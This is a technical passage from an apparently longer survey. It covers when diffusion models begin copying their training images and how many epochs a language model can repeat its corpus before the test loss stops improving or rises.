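Here the xᵢ are the training images, Δ is the variance of the noise, c = √(1 − Δ) is the factor by which the noising process shrinks an image, and the weights wᵢ sum to 1. At high noise levels the guess is a blend of many training images. At Δ = 0.02, if one training image's squared distance from y is smaller than another's by 1, it gets more than 10¹⁰ times the weight, so the guess is almost exactly the nearest training image. A model that fits its training set perfectly therefore generates copies of its training images, unless the training set is astronomically large.

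In ordinary regression, a model can sometimes fit every noisy target and still predict well. A diffusion model, however, can generate new images only if something keeps it from fitting the training set perfectly. One possible reason is that training stops before it reaches a perfect fit.

### Experiments on photographs of faces

To test this, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets on 32 by 32 pixel greyscale faces from the CelebA dataset in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*. U-Nets are convolutional networks that process an image at several resolutions. The training sets ranged from 128 to 32,768 images, and the main network had 4 million parameters. The learning rate was constant, so the number of steps is proportional to training time t.

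At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 images and measured their quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better samples. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

Sample quality settled after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies of training images appeared later, after around 300 steps per training image, or about 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and nearly 10 million for 32,768. When Bonnaire and colleagues divided the number of steps by the number of training images, P, and divided each copying curve by its final height, the curves for all dataset sizes coincided.

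The losses, measured at Δ ≈ 0.02, behaved the same way. Training and test loss were almost identical at first, but then the training loss kept falling while the test loss rose. The time at which they diverged was also proportional to P. With 32,768 images, the two losses were still close after 11 million steps.

These figures imply that, with 330 training images, the model starts copying them at about the same time as its sample quality stops improving. With fewer images, copying starts before quality stops improving. With 32,768 images, copying starts after almost 100 times as much training as good samples require.

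Wider networks produced good samples sooner and also began copying training images sooner. Bonnaire and colleagues compared three widths, with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, and found that both times were inversely proportional to the width. Doubling the width of the main network would therefore bring good samples at about 50,000 steps and copying at about 150 steps per training image. The ratio between the two times stays the same, so training must stop earlier for a wider network, but the dataset doesn't need to be larger.

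The FID score was a poor indicator of copying. With 1,024 training images, it was 35.1 at 190,000 steps, when there were no copies. By 1.62 million steps it had improved to 19.1, even though 34% of the generated images were copies, according to the final supplement (an earlier version gives 47%). So the plateau in quality was not completely flat, and copies of real photographs can score well. The copying test also misses a perfect copy if the training set contains the image twice, because the nearest and second-nearest distances are then equal.

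#### An independent replication

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same linear delay with a much larger U-Net (about 500 million parameters) trained on 2,048 to 16,384 colour images from CIFAR-10. They used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. After 262,144 steps, 1% of the generated images were copies for the largest training set, compared with 100% for the smaller ones. For the largest set, stopping at the onset gave no copies and an FID of 5.4, the best of the run. FID got worse once copying began. They measured it against all of CIFAR-10, so a loss of variety raised the score.

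With 16,384 images, copying began within 262,144 steps, or 16 steps per image, compared with 300 for the faces. The number of steps before copying begins seems to be proportional to P in different training jobs, but the number of steps per image has to be measured in a run with the same network, optimiser and learning rate.

Favero and colleagues also trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 faces, with no image in common, and generated images from the same starting noise. Before the onset, the two networks produced nearly identical images. Afterwards, each network's images became more like its own training set. This is strong evidence that the networks learn what the faces have in common early in training. The delay also grew linearly with the amount of training data for a diffusion model of text.

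### Why the losses separate before copies appear

In the face experiments, the test loss began to rise before the first copies appeared, and this lag was consistent across dataset sizes. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute it to the extra training a network needs to fit the training images closely enough to reproduce them. The loss measures small errors in the predicted noise, while a copy appears only if the whole chain of denoising steps ends near one training image.

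Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, find a sharper version of this distinction in a kernel model trained on about as many images as each image has pixels. Its training loss can fall to zero without the model copying any training images, because it fits them through narrow spikes around each one, which the generating process almost never reaches. Its samples still deteriorate at nearly the same time as it overfits, because away from the spikes the model no longer captures how the pixels vary together.

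Overfitting can therefore do harm even when a model produces no copies of its training data. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) describes a phase like this in neural networks trained on artificial data that follow known rules. As memorisation began, the networks overproduced the most common rule, and fewer of their samples were valid. The test loss generally rose before the distribution of samples got worse, so it gave an earlier warning.

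### Which eigenvalues carry memorisation

Bonnaire and colleagues explain the linear delay with a random-feature model. The images are random vectors with d coordinates. A fixed random layer computes N features of each noisy image, and gradient descent trains only the output weights. The modes are the eigenvectors of the features' correlation matrix, averaged over the P training images and the noise.

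When N is larger than P and both are much larger than d, the eigenvalues fall into three groups:

| Number of modes | Size of eigenvalues | Effect of learning these modes |
|---|---|---|
| d | of order N/d, independent of P | training and test loss fall together |
| P | about v²N/P when N is much larger than P | training loss falls, test loss rises |
| N − P − d | a small constant, s² | none |

The middle group of modes is responsible for memorisation. It contains one mode per training image, because the nonlinear part of the features gives each image a component in its own nearly random direction in feature space. This component has squared length of about v²N, where v² depends on the activation function and the noise level. Averaging over the training set gives each image a weight of 1/P, so the eigenvalue is about v²N/P. The eigenvalues for patterns that images share do not shrink with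 P in this way, because all P images contribute to them.

In this model, the speed of a mode is proportional to Δ·(d/N) times its eigenvalue. The shared patterns therefore take a time of order 1/Δ, which does not depend on P. The image-specific modes take a time of about

t_mem ∝ P/(d·v²·Δ)

and N cancels. The modes that cause the damage all have similar eigenvalues, so this resembles the flat-spectrum case with P much smaller than N, where the optimal stopping time was also proportional to P. More data delays memorisation here because it slows down the harmful modes, whereas with a power-law spectrum it makes additional slow modes worth learning.

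The proportionality is approximate when P is not far below N. The exact group stretches from s² + v²(√(N/P) − 1)² to s² + v²(√(N/P) + 1)², and Bonnaire and colleagues use the lower edge to set the time scale. For their simulations, with N = 64d and P between 4d and 32d, this formula predicts that each doubling of the data delays memorisation by a factor of roughly 1.8 to 2.3. Dividing time by the predicted scale made the simulated training and test losses separate at the same point for the different values of P. When P exceeds N, the model has too few features to memorise the training set, and a much smaller gap remains.

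Bonnaire and colleagues also use the theory to show that, before memorisation starts, while the model is learning the shared patterns, the gap is at most of order √(d/P). The early law, with a gap proportional to 1/P, satisfies this bound, but the bound is too loose to confirm the law. The theory also doesn't explain why wider U-Nets memorise sooner, since N cancels. A likely reason is that widening an ordinary network without rescaling its learning rate speeds up all its modes.

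Two later results suggest that the mechanism isn't limited to random features. Favero and colleagues derive a lower bound on the memorisation time for a broad class of kernels. The bound is also proportional to P, again because each image carries a weight of 1/P. In simulations, one-layer networks followed this scaling even when they learned their features. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, found the same separation of shared and image-specific modes in the tangent kernel of trained U-Nets. Penalising only the image-specific part suppressed memorisation, which is more direct evidence that these modes cause memorisation than matching curves would be.

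### Full-batch training and the number of repetitions

At a fixed batch size, a constant number of steps per image means that the network trains on each image a constant number of times. With batches of 512, 300 steps per image means training on each image about 154,000 times. The linear delay could then arise simply because a network copies an image after training on it enough times, and reaching that number takes more steps with a larger dataset.

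Full-batch training can test this explanation because each step uses every image once. After a given number of steps, every image has been used the same number of times, whatever P is. If that number determined when copying begins, copying would begin at the same step for every dataset size. Bonnaire and colleagues trained this way with 128, 256 and 512 images, and the step at which copying began was still proportional to P.

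The table applies the rule of 300 steps per image to their batch sizes.

| Images P | Batch size | Steps at onset | Visits per image at onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 38,000 | 38,000 |
| 512 | 512 | 154,000 | 154,000 |
| 2,048 | 512 | 614,000 | 154,000 |
| 32,768 | 512 | 9.8 million | 154,000 |

Only the full-batch rows distinguish the two explanations, and they cover just a factor of four in P, but other experiments support them. Bonnaire and colleagues also used full batches on eight-dimensional data drawn from two overlapping clusters, and found that the delay grew linearly with the number of examples from 256 to 4,096. Favero and colleagues found that the onset step stayed essentially the same when they switched from small batches to full batches.

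#### How this fits with the claim that reuse causes the gap

This control is consistent with the earlier sections, which traced the gap to reused examples, because the effect of a visit depends on the batch size. As in the minibatch version of the early law, each visit has a weight of η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size, so by time t the visits to one example have a combined weight of t/P, whatever the batch size. When full-batch training goes from 128 to 512 images, each image is still visited once per step, but each visit has a quarter of the weight, so it takes four times as many visits to have the same effect.

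The full-batch control shows that the number of visits to each image doesn't explain the delay, but a gap still requires reusing data, since a run on fresh data has none. Bonnaire and colleagues conclude that larger datasets reshape the loss landscape, and the 1/P weight of each image gives a concrete account of how.

The number of visits also cancels in the analysis by Urfin and colleagues, who give each training image m noisy copies, one for each visit. The image-specific eigenvalues are then proportional to m and the shared ones to mP/d. Because the loss is an average over all mP copies, the learning time of a mode is proportional to mP/d divided by its eigenvalue. The factor m cancels, so the image-specific modes take a time of order P/d to learn and the shared ones a time of order 1. With only one noisy copy per image, the image-specific group doesn't exist.

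Experiments at a single batch size can't show whether memorisation depends on visits per example or on t/P. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports that memorisation curves for different dataset sizes coincide when plotted against visits per example, with an onset near 10,000, and concludes that updates per example govern memorisation. But if the batch size is constant, the curves would coincide equally well against t/P.

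If overfitting begins at a fixed t/P, the number of epochs before it begins is proportional to B/η, the batch size divided by the learning rate. Doubling the batch size at the same learning rate doubles that number, while doubling both leaves it unchanged.

Results for image classifiers are broadly consistent with this. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) counts the epochs a network needs to reach 95% accuracy on its training set and fits this number with a + b/P, so the number of visits to each example falls towards a constant as the dataset size P grows. At a fixed batch size, the number of steps is a constant plus a term proportional to P. Scaling the batch size and learning rate with the dataset changed the epoch counts only slightly.

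### Two-layer networks that learn a feature

Diffusion models are an unusual case, since their optimum is to copy the training set. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, study ordinary regression with noisy targets. Their network has m hidden neurons:

f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x)

where σ(·) is the activation function. Gradient flow trains both the output weights aᵢ and the first-layer weights wᵢ, which keep length 1. The inputs are random vectors with d coordinates, and the target depends on only one hidden direction in them, plus label noise. A network that finds this direction can predict far better than one with fixed features.

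The network has about md parameters, and the analysis keeps the ratio P/(md) fixed as m, d and P grow. A network twice as wide therefore gets twice as much data. One unit of time in the equations corresponds to P/d units of t, so the clearest results are ratios between the durations of different stages.

Suppose first that the output weights start at a size that does not depend on m. Training then passes through these stages:

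| Time, in their units | Training error | Test error | Typical output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| of order 1 | falls | falls by the same amount | stays of order 1 |
| between 1 and m | falls slowly | roughly constant | grows |
| of order m and beyond | falls to zero | rises | reaches order √m |

In the first stage the network learns the hidden direction, and in the simplest case its test error approaches the label noise level, the lowest error possible. Serious overfitting takes about m times as long. Doubling both the data and the width therefore doubles the ratio of overfitting time to useful learning time.

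The delay comes from the time the output weights take to grow. By a theorem of Peter Bartlett, a network of this kind can fit pure noise only if its average output weight is at least proportional to the noise's standard deviation times √(P/d), so fitting more data requires larger weights. When P/(md) is fixed, the required size grows as √m, and gradient flow takes a time of order m to reach it. The rest of the network adjusts quickly, so at any moment the network's errors are close to those of a network with output weights held at their current size.

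#### How the learned feature is lost

As the output weights approach the size needed to fit the noise, the first-layer weights turn away from the hidden direction. Their component in that direction shrinks to order 1/√m, about what a random vector would have if d were comparable to m. The test error rises to that of a kernel method whose features do not depend on the data. Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning". Late training in a linear model adds errors from fitted noise but keeps the learned signal. In this network, it also destroys the representation needed for good predictions, so correcting the output layer afterwards would not fully repair the damage.

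#### Why the initial weights matter

If the output weights instead start at a size proportional to √m, the network already has much of the capacity it needs to fit noise. It first learns only the best linear approximation to the target, in a time of order 1/m. The first-layer weights then move substantially in a time of order 1, but at right angles to the hidden direction. The training error falls while the test error stays constant, as in the flat stage Ghosh and colleagues found for kernel methods.

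Above a threshold, the network fits all its noisy targets during this stage. Below it, the output weights must still grow, and the fit takes a time of order m. In both cases, the network misses some or all of the feature learning. A long delay before overfitting is therefore not enough to make early stopping useful, because the network must also learn something worthwhile before it overfits.

#### Do larger networks overfit later?

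Montanari and Urbani conclude that larger networks start to overfit later, while Bonnaire and colleagues found that wider U-Nets memorise sooner. The two comparisons hold different things fixed. In the two-layer analysis, the dataset grows with the network, and the factor 1/m keeps a wider network from learning faster just because it has more neurons. In the U-Net experiments, the network gets wider while the data and learning rate stay the same. Someone with a fixed dataset is in the second situation and shouldn't expect a larger model to allow more training before overfitting starts.

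#### How firm the two-layer result is

These results come from dynamical mean-field theory, with the network's errors approximated by normally distributed random functions. The predictions agreed well with simulations of two-layer networks, including runs with 200 input coordinates and P/(md) = 0.3. Montanari and Urbani also prove, without the approximation, that with small initial weights the gap is at most proportional to (1 + t)²/√m, where t is training time in their units. This guarantees a small gap only up to times well below m^(1/4). For m = 10,000, m^(1/4) is 10, while the predicted onset of overfitting is around 10,000. The proof therefore shows that wide networks don't overfit immediately, but the time scale of order m is supported only by the approximate theory and the simulations.

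### Adam, learning rates and larger datasets

The main face experiments used stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Bonnaire and colleagues repeated them with Adam on 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 faces. Overfitting again began at a time proportional to P, though both good samples and copies appeared after far fewer steps. The two-layer study covers only gradient flow and stochastic gradient descent, so it is unknown whether the time scales would stay separate with Adam, or whether Adam would cause the same loss of features.

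Both studies keep the learning rate constant during each run, whereas most practical training varies it. Varying the learning rate could affect more than the conversion from steps to t. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) describes work by Wu and colleagues in which a large learning rate prevents memorisation altogether. Gradient descent can settle only in minima whose curvature is below a limit inversely proportional to the learning rate η, and the minimum that reproduces the training images is too sharp. A run that starts with a large learning rate and lowers it late might therefore begin to memorise only after the drop.

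The datasets were also small by current standards. At 300 steps per image, memorising a million images would take 300 million steps, far more than a typical run. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* uses this extrapolation to explain why large image generators show little memorisation. But the extrapolation goes well beyond the tested range, and large models such as Stable Diffusion do reproduce some of their training images.

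Duplicates could explain part of this. If an image appears k times in the training set, its weight in the average loss is k/P instead of 1/P, and the theory predicts that the model memorises it about k times sooner. An image with 1,000 copies in a set of a million would then be at risk of memorisation after 300,000 steps. Neither study tests this, but a small subset is likely to contain far fewer copies of any one image than the full dataset, which is a reason to remove duplicates before extrapolating an onset time from the subset.

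## Choosing how many times a language model repeats its data

A team that trains a language model on a fixed corpus has to choose the number of epochs before the run starts, because the learning-rate schedule usually depends on the planned length. With P distinct tokens, N parameters and E epochs, the model processes E·P tokens, which takes about 6·N·E·P arithmetic operations. Too few epochs leave part of the corpus unlearned, while too many waste compute and can make the model worse.

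Repeating data has two limits. After some number of epochs, another pass lowers the test loss much less than spending the same compute on new text would. After a different and usually larger number, the test loss starts to rise. Studies of repeated data measure one limit or the other, and much of the apparent disagreement between them comes from treating the two as the same.

### The four-epoch rule

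Until 2023, most large language models trained for a single epoch. The standard planning tool was the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues had published the year before:

test loss = L₀ + c₁/N^α + c₂/(EP)^β

L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The second term is the extra loss from using a small model, and the third is the extra loss from processing few tokens. Under this law, a token that the model sees for the tenth time counts the same as a new one.

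Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) to measure how repeating data affects loss. In their best-known comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a validation loss only 0.5% higher than the same size of model trained for one epoch on 178 billion. This result led to the common rule that repeating data for up to four epochs is nearly as good as using new data.

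For longer runs, they replaced the number of tokens processed with a smaller effective number:

effective tokens = P·(1 + E₀·(1 − exp(−(E − 1)/E₀)))

The fitted constant E₀ was about 15. With this value, four epochs count as 3.7 epochs of new data, and 16 epochs count as 10.5. Repeating the data more times never makes it count as more than 16 epochs of new data.

This formula cannot show overfitting, because the effective number of tokens always grows with E and so the predicted loss falls or stays flat. Muennighoff and colleagues did see the loss rise in some runs, and they note that the formula greatly underestimates the final loss of models such as one trained for 44 epochs. They left the rise out of the formula because they expected suitable regularisation to prevent it.

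### Adding a cost for repetition

Later scaling laws include the harm explicitly. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion tokens, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-epoch runs and used it to predict the others as if every token were new. The real losses were higher than predicted. The difference grew faster than in proportion to the number of repeats, and it was larger for bigger models and smaller corpora. Their simplest correction adds one term to the law:

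c₃·(E − 1)·N/P

An extra epoch now reduces the term for tokens processed and increases the term for repetition. With this single new constant, the law fitted much better than the effective-token formula, even on the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues had published. Versions that also fit exponents for the number of repeats and the ratio N/P did better still.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) proposes another form, with separate terms for a model that is too small, a run that is too short, and overfitting. The overfitting term depends on N and P but not on the number of epochs, so the predicted loss can rise as the model grows but not as training continues. This makes the law of little use for finding the epoch at which a given model starts to get worse.

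Chai and Xiong measured the cost of repetition without relying on a fitted law. On web text from CommonCrawl, they trained models of five sizes for 1 to 16 epochs and compared each repeated run with one on the same number of new tokens. The excess loss, in bits per byte of text, was about

0.020·z^1.07, with z = (E − 1)·N/P

where N includes the embedding tables that turn tokens into vectors. The variable z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of distinct tokens per parameter, the same combination that Lovelace and colleagues use.

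This relation explains why four epochs looked harmless. Suppose a model processes 20 tokens per parameter in total, roughly the Chinchilla recommendation. With four epochs, the corpus has five distinct tokens per parameter, z is 0.6, and the excess loss is about 0.01 bits per byte, or around 1%. With 16 epochs, the corpus has only 1.25 distinct tokens per parameter, z is 12, and the excess loss is about 0.29 bits per byte.

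In 21 of the 80 repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check, the final loss was higher than after a single epoch on the same corpus. A formula that only discounts repeated tokens cannot produce this result, because the lowest value it can give them is zero.

### When repeated tokens lose their value

The effective-token formula uses the same constant, 15, for corpora of every size. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, argue that the constant should grow with the corpus. They define the effective reuse rate as how many times larger a corpus would have to be for one epoch on it to match E epochs on the original. If five epochs on a billion tokens are as good as one epoch on four billion, the rate is 4.

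They calculate this rate for linear regression with label noise, where the smallest eigenvalue λ_min is above zero. The model takes one example per step, and for each number of epochs it uses the best constant learning rate η. With N weights and noise variance σ², the excess test loss is approximately

C·exp(−2λ_min·η·E·P) + (η/2)·σ²·Σλ + σ²N/P

The first term is the signal the model has not yet learned in the direction it learns most slowly. The second is the random error from updating on one example at a time. The third is the error from label noise in a finite sample, which matters only once the model has repeated the data enough times.

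More epochs let the model use a smaller learning rate and still learn the signal. The best rate is about log(EP)/(2λ_min·EP), so the second term falls almost in proportion to 1/(EP), while the third does not change. The two are equal at about

E ≈ (λ_mean/(4λ_min))·log P

An extra epoch is worth about as much as new data when the number of epochs is well below this number, but adds almost nothing when it is well above, where the reuse rate stays near this value. The useful number of repetitions therefore grows as log P.

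In this theory, the test loss flattens but never rises. The training time t, which is the accumulated learning rate η·E·P, is only log(EP)/(2λ_min), so adding epochs barely increases it. The extra passes mainly average out the randomness of single-example updates. By contrast, in an ordinary run with a fixed learning rate, every additional epoch adds the same amount of training time.

The logarithm also depends on keeping the learning rate constant within each run. Yan and colleagues point out that a single pass with a decaying rate already comes within a constant factor of the best possible error, so the benefit of repetition in this setting has an upper limit that does not grow with P.

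#### A power of P instead of a logarithm

For data with a power-law structure, they prove faster growth. Suppose each example contains one feature, the i-th feature appears with a frequency proportional to i^(−s), and its eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−b), with b larger than s. There is no label noise. A corpus of P examples contains roughly the first P^(1/s) features. The model needs a number of steps proportional to i^b to learn feature i, so it learns the last of these after about P^(b/s) steps. Dividing by the P steps in an epoch gives

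useful epochs ∝ P^(b/s − 1)

In a simulation with b = 4.5 and s = 3.5, the predicted exponent was 0.286 and the fitted exponent was 0.279. With either value, ten times as much data allows nearly twice as many useful epochs.

#### Tests on language models

To test the idea on language models, Yan and colleagues trained a model with 117 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on five corpora of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. A run on 200 billion new tokens served as the reference. They recorded the epoch at which the reuse rate first fell below 75% of the number of epochs. With P in billions and natural logarithms, the result was about

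E = 5.21 + 0.80·log P

This gives 3.9 epochs for the smallest corpus and 5.8 for the largest. A second experiment lowered the learning rate to almost zero over one additional epoch, as practical runs usually do. The number of epochs then grew about three times as fast, as 2.35·log P. Both fits support the claim that the number grows with corpus size, but they cover only a tenfold range of sizes, too narrow to tell a logarithm from a small power.

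Chai and Xiong calculate the average value of a repeated token. They find how many new tokens would have produced the same loss in one epoch, subtract the number of unique tokens in the training data, and divide by the number of repeated tokens. A value of 1 means that repeated tokens reduce the loss as much as new ones. In the second epoch, the value was between 0.87 and 1.02 at every training budget. After eight epochs, the average value had fallen to about 0.65 for models that processed 300 tokens per parameter, and to zero or below for those that processed only 5.

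They define the critical epoch count as the number of epochs at which the average repeat is worth half a new token, and fit it as

E_half ≈ 2.7·(EP/N)^0.24

where EP/N is the number of tokens processed per parameter and N excludes embeddings. The 35 measured values scatter around this by about 8%. For a fixed corpus, E appears on both sides, and solving for it gives

E_half ≈ 3.7·(P/N)^0.32

Ten times as much data therefore roughly doubles the critical count for the same model. The count grows because the harm from repetition falls quickly as the number of distinct tokens per parameter increases, while the benefit the repeated run misses by not using new data falls much more slowly.

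These values are hard to measure for long runs, where the loss curve is nearly flat. In a run that went through 25 billion tokens twice, the second epoch was worth 0.85 times as much as the same amount of new data. Changing the final loss by 0.002 bits per byte, the smallest difference that Chai and Xiong treat as meaningful, moved this value to as low as 0.63 or as high as 1.12.

### When the test loss turns up

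To find the minimum itself, Chai and Xiong trained models of eight sizes on the same billion tokens. The three smallest, with up to 59 million parameters, showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 epochs. The table shows the other five, with losses in bits per byte. The last column compares 32 epochs with one.

| Parameters | Distinct tokens per parameter | Best epoch count | Lowest measured loss | Change in loss from 1 to 32 epochs |
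|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 7.9 | 15.3 | 1.015 | −0.087 |
| 252 million | 4.0 | 7.9 | 0.999 | −0.056 |
| 511 million | 2.0 | 5.8 | 0.993 | −0.009 |
| 1 billion | 1.0 | 4.1 | 0.979 | +0.191 |
| 2 billion | 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.964 | +0.496 |

They summarise the minima as

E_best ≈ 4.5·(P/N)^0.51

The larger models reach their minimum test loss sooner, and their test loss rises faster afterwards, but their minimum is still lower. Training a large model on a small corpus can therefore be reasonable if the run is short.

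In Yang and colleagues' runs on FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, larger models also reached their lowest loss sooner. Depth and width both contributed, and parameter count alone explained the trend about as well as depth and width treated separately. Larger models also reached a slightly lower loss. Doubling the model's size reduced the part of the lowest loss above the fitted floor by less than 2%, while doubling the corpus reduced it by 11%.

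#### Why larger models overfit sooner

The penalty that Lovelace and colleagues add to the scaling law gives a simple explanation. Another epoch lowers the term for tokens processed by about βc₂P^(−β)·E^(−β−1), which does not depend on the size of the model. It raises the repetition penalty by c₃N/P, which does. The benefit therefore falls to the level of the cost sooner in a larger model. Setting the two equal gives

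E_best ∝ (P^(1−β)/N)^(1/(1+β))

With β = 0.19, the value Chai and Xiong fitted to their single-epoch runs, the simple penalty predicts that doubling the model's size will reduce the best epoch count by 44%. The measured reductions are smaller, about 30% in their fixed-corpus runs and 20% in those of Yang and colleagues.

It also doesn't explain why the harm should be proportional to N. Part of the reason may be that a larger network often learns more per step, as the wider image generators did. But Yang and colleagues adjusted the learning rates for width and depth, which should remove much of that difference, and their larger models still overfitted first. Another likely reason is that a model with more parameters can store more of the details peculiar to its training text, and each pass gives it another chance to store them.

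Choosing the number of epochs well does not entirely remove the disadvantage of limited data. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tuned the number of epochs and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and still found that a limited corpus reduces the performance of larger models more than that of smaller ones.

### Why more data can mean fewer epochs

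The results of Yan and colleagues and of Chai and Xiong imply that, for a fixed model, a larger corpus can be repeated more times. But in Yang and colleagues' runs, the best number of epochs fell as the corpus grew from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The table compares the three results.

| Study | What the epoch count marks | Training recipe | Effect of ten times the data on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
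| Yan and colleagues | reuse rate falls to 75% of epochs | constant learning rate, weight decay 0.1 | rises from 3.9 to 5.8 epochs |
| Chai and Xiong | average repeat is worth half a new token | decaying learning rate, no weight decay | about doubles |
| Yang and colleagues | test loss is lowest | constant learning rate, no weight decay | falls from 14 to 9 epochs |

The last row is consistent with the claim that more data delays overfitting once epochs are converted to steps. Each step processed 131,072 tokens, so an epoch took 76 steps on the smallest corpus and 763 on the largest. The minimum moved from about step 1,070 to about step 6,900. Ten times as much data delayed overfitting by a factor of only 6.4, so the minimum came after fewer epochs.

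The rows also measure different things. The counts in the first two compare repeated text with new text, and they can be reached long before the loss starts to rise. For the 59-million-parameter model on a billion tokens, the formula for the critical count gives 9 epochs, but the loss still wasn't rising at 64. With one distinct token per parameter, the two limits almost coincide. The billion-parameter model had its lowest loss at 4.1 epochs, when the average repeated token was still worth 0.59 of a new one. The average can be that high at the minimum because the second epoch is so valuable and only the last repeats are worthless.

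Studies disagree on whether more data makes the test loss reach its minimum after more epochs or fewer. When Chai and Xiong trained a billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens, its test loss was lowest near the fourth epoch, but with 4 billion tokens it still improved between the fourth and eighth epochs. Yang and colleagues found that the minimum came after fewer epochs with more data. The theory for power-law spectra with noisy targets allows both results, depending on whether the spectral exponent b is larger or smaller than the task exponent a, but nobody has measured these exponents for the two sets of transformers.

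Another possible explanation for the fall in the best number of epochs is that a new model needs a certain number of steps to learn the most common patterns of language, however small its corpus is. The best counts of 14 epochs for the smallest corpus and 9 for the largest would fit a model that needs about 420 steps for this, plus 8.4 passes through the corpus. Those steps amount to 5.6 epochs of the smallest corpus but only 0.6 of the largest. If this explanation is right, the best count should level off near 8 on larger corpora. The power law that Yang and colleagues fitted predicts about 6 at a billion tokens, so a single run of that size would help to decide between the two predictions.

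#### Learning rate and batch size

The training recipe alone can change the best number of epochs by a factor of two. Chai and Xiong trained models of 45 million, 185 million and 1 billion parameters on web text, with about one distinct token per parameter, and found the lowest loss near four epochs. For Yang and colleagues' 85-million-parameter model, trained on 100 million tokens, the lowest loss came at nine epochs.

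Lowering the learning rate at the end of a run probably accounts for some of this. In one of Chai and Xiong's experiments, the loss after eight epochs on repeated data was 0.113 bits per byte higher than with new data just before the final decay, and 0.169 higher after it. A model trained at a high learning rate throughout doesn't fit its training text as closely. Yang and colleagues used a constant rate and took the best point along a single run, so their counts may be too high for a run whose learning rate decays to zero.

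Batch size also affects the best number of epochs. In another series, Chai and Xiong increased the corpus in proportion to the model, keeping 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter. The best epoch count on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 as the model grew from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, but the batch also grew 16-fold. In the experiments with image generators, a larger batch at the same learning rate allowed more epochs before overfitting, so the growing batch may have offset a decline that would have appeared with a constant batch. Yang and colleagues kept the batch constant, and the trends they measured would predict a fall of about two-thirds in the best epoch count when the model and corpus both grow tenfold.

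### Splitting compute between model size and epochs

A team with a fixed compute budget that hasn't settled on a model size can train a small model for many epochs or a large one for few. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend increasing both model size and the number of epochs, with epochs growing slightly faster. Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs once compute is plentiful.

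Lovelace and colleagues trace the difference to the constants for single-epoch training, which Muennighoff and colleagues took from runs by Hoffmann and colleagues instead of fitting them to their own. Those constants explain only 71% of the variance in Muennighoff and colleagues' single-epoch losses, while refitted constants explain 99%. With the old constants, the effective-parameter formula treats large models as having little extra capacity. With the new ones, this effect nearly disappears and the two analyses agree.

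Lovelace and colleagues also trained models with the configurations that each law predicts are best. The table shows their results for 500 million distinct tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, so lower is better.

| Law used to choose | Choice with 10¹⁹ operations | Perplexity | Choice with 2 × 10¹⁹ operations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 390 million parameters, 8 epochs | 18.95 | 700 million parameters, 10 epochs | 20.44 |
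| Muennighoff and colleagues | 550 million parameters, 6 epochs | 18.65 | 950 million parameters, 7 epochs | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million parameters, 5 epochs | 18.48 | 2.2 billion parameters, 3 epochs | 17.73 |

At the smaller compute budget, the choice hardly matters. At the larger one, following the first two laws uses twice the compute and produces a worse model, because they increase both parameters and epochs on a corpus too small for both increases. These runs used ordinary weight decay. Stronger weight decay cut the repetition penalty by about 70%, which changes the best split of compute between parameters and epochs.

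Chai and Xiong also find little to gain from an exact split while compute is modest. Up to the point where their predicted loss stops improving, a plan that treats repeats as new data adds at most 0.002 bits per byte to the loss. For 500 million tokens, that point is at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and for a billion tokens it is at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs. Within the range of their fit, compute beyond that point raises the predicted loss. The fit does not include very large models that process fewer than five tokens per parameter. In their separate runs on a billion tokens, one such model, with 2 billion parameters and four epochs of training, had the lowest loss.

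### What the token counts leave out

A model can repeat some corpora more times than others of the same size before it overfits. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on seven kinds of text, with 200 million tokens of each. Every run improved for at least four epochs. By the sixteenth, the loss on computer code had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen. The loss generally rose faster on sources with more predictable token frequencies. In the series with 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter, the best epoch count was 2.5 to 3.1 for code and about 4 for web text.

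Going through the whole corpus before starting again is much better than repeating each portion several times in a row. Consecutive repetition raised the test loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. It also nearly closed the gap in loss between text the model had trained on and text it had not, from 0.10 to 0.005 for a 511-million-parameter model with eight epochs, probably because the model forgets each portion's details after moving on. Since a bad model can have a small gap, the gap alone is not a safe way to choose between data orders.

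Many teams repeat only part of their data, such as a small collection of high-quality text within a larger mixture. When half of the training tokens came from a subset repeated eight times, test loss rose by 0.02 to 0.03 bits per byte for models that processed 20 tokens per parameter. Repeating the subset twice raised it by at most 0.004. Spreading the same total number of extra repeats over more text was slightly better than concentrating them.

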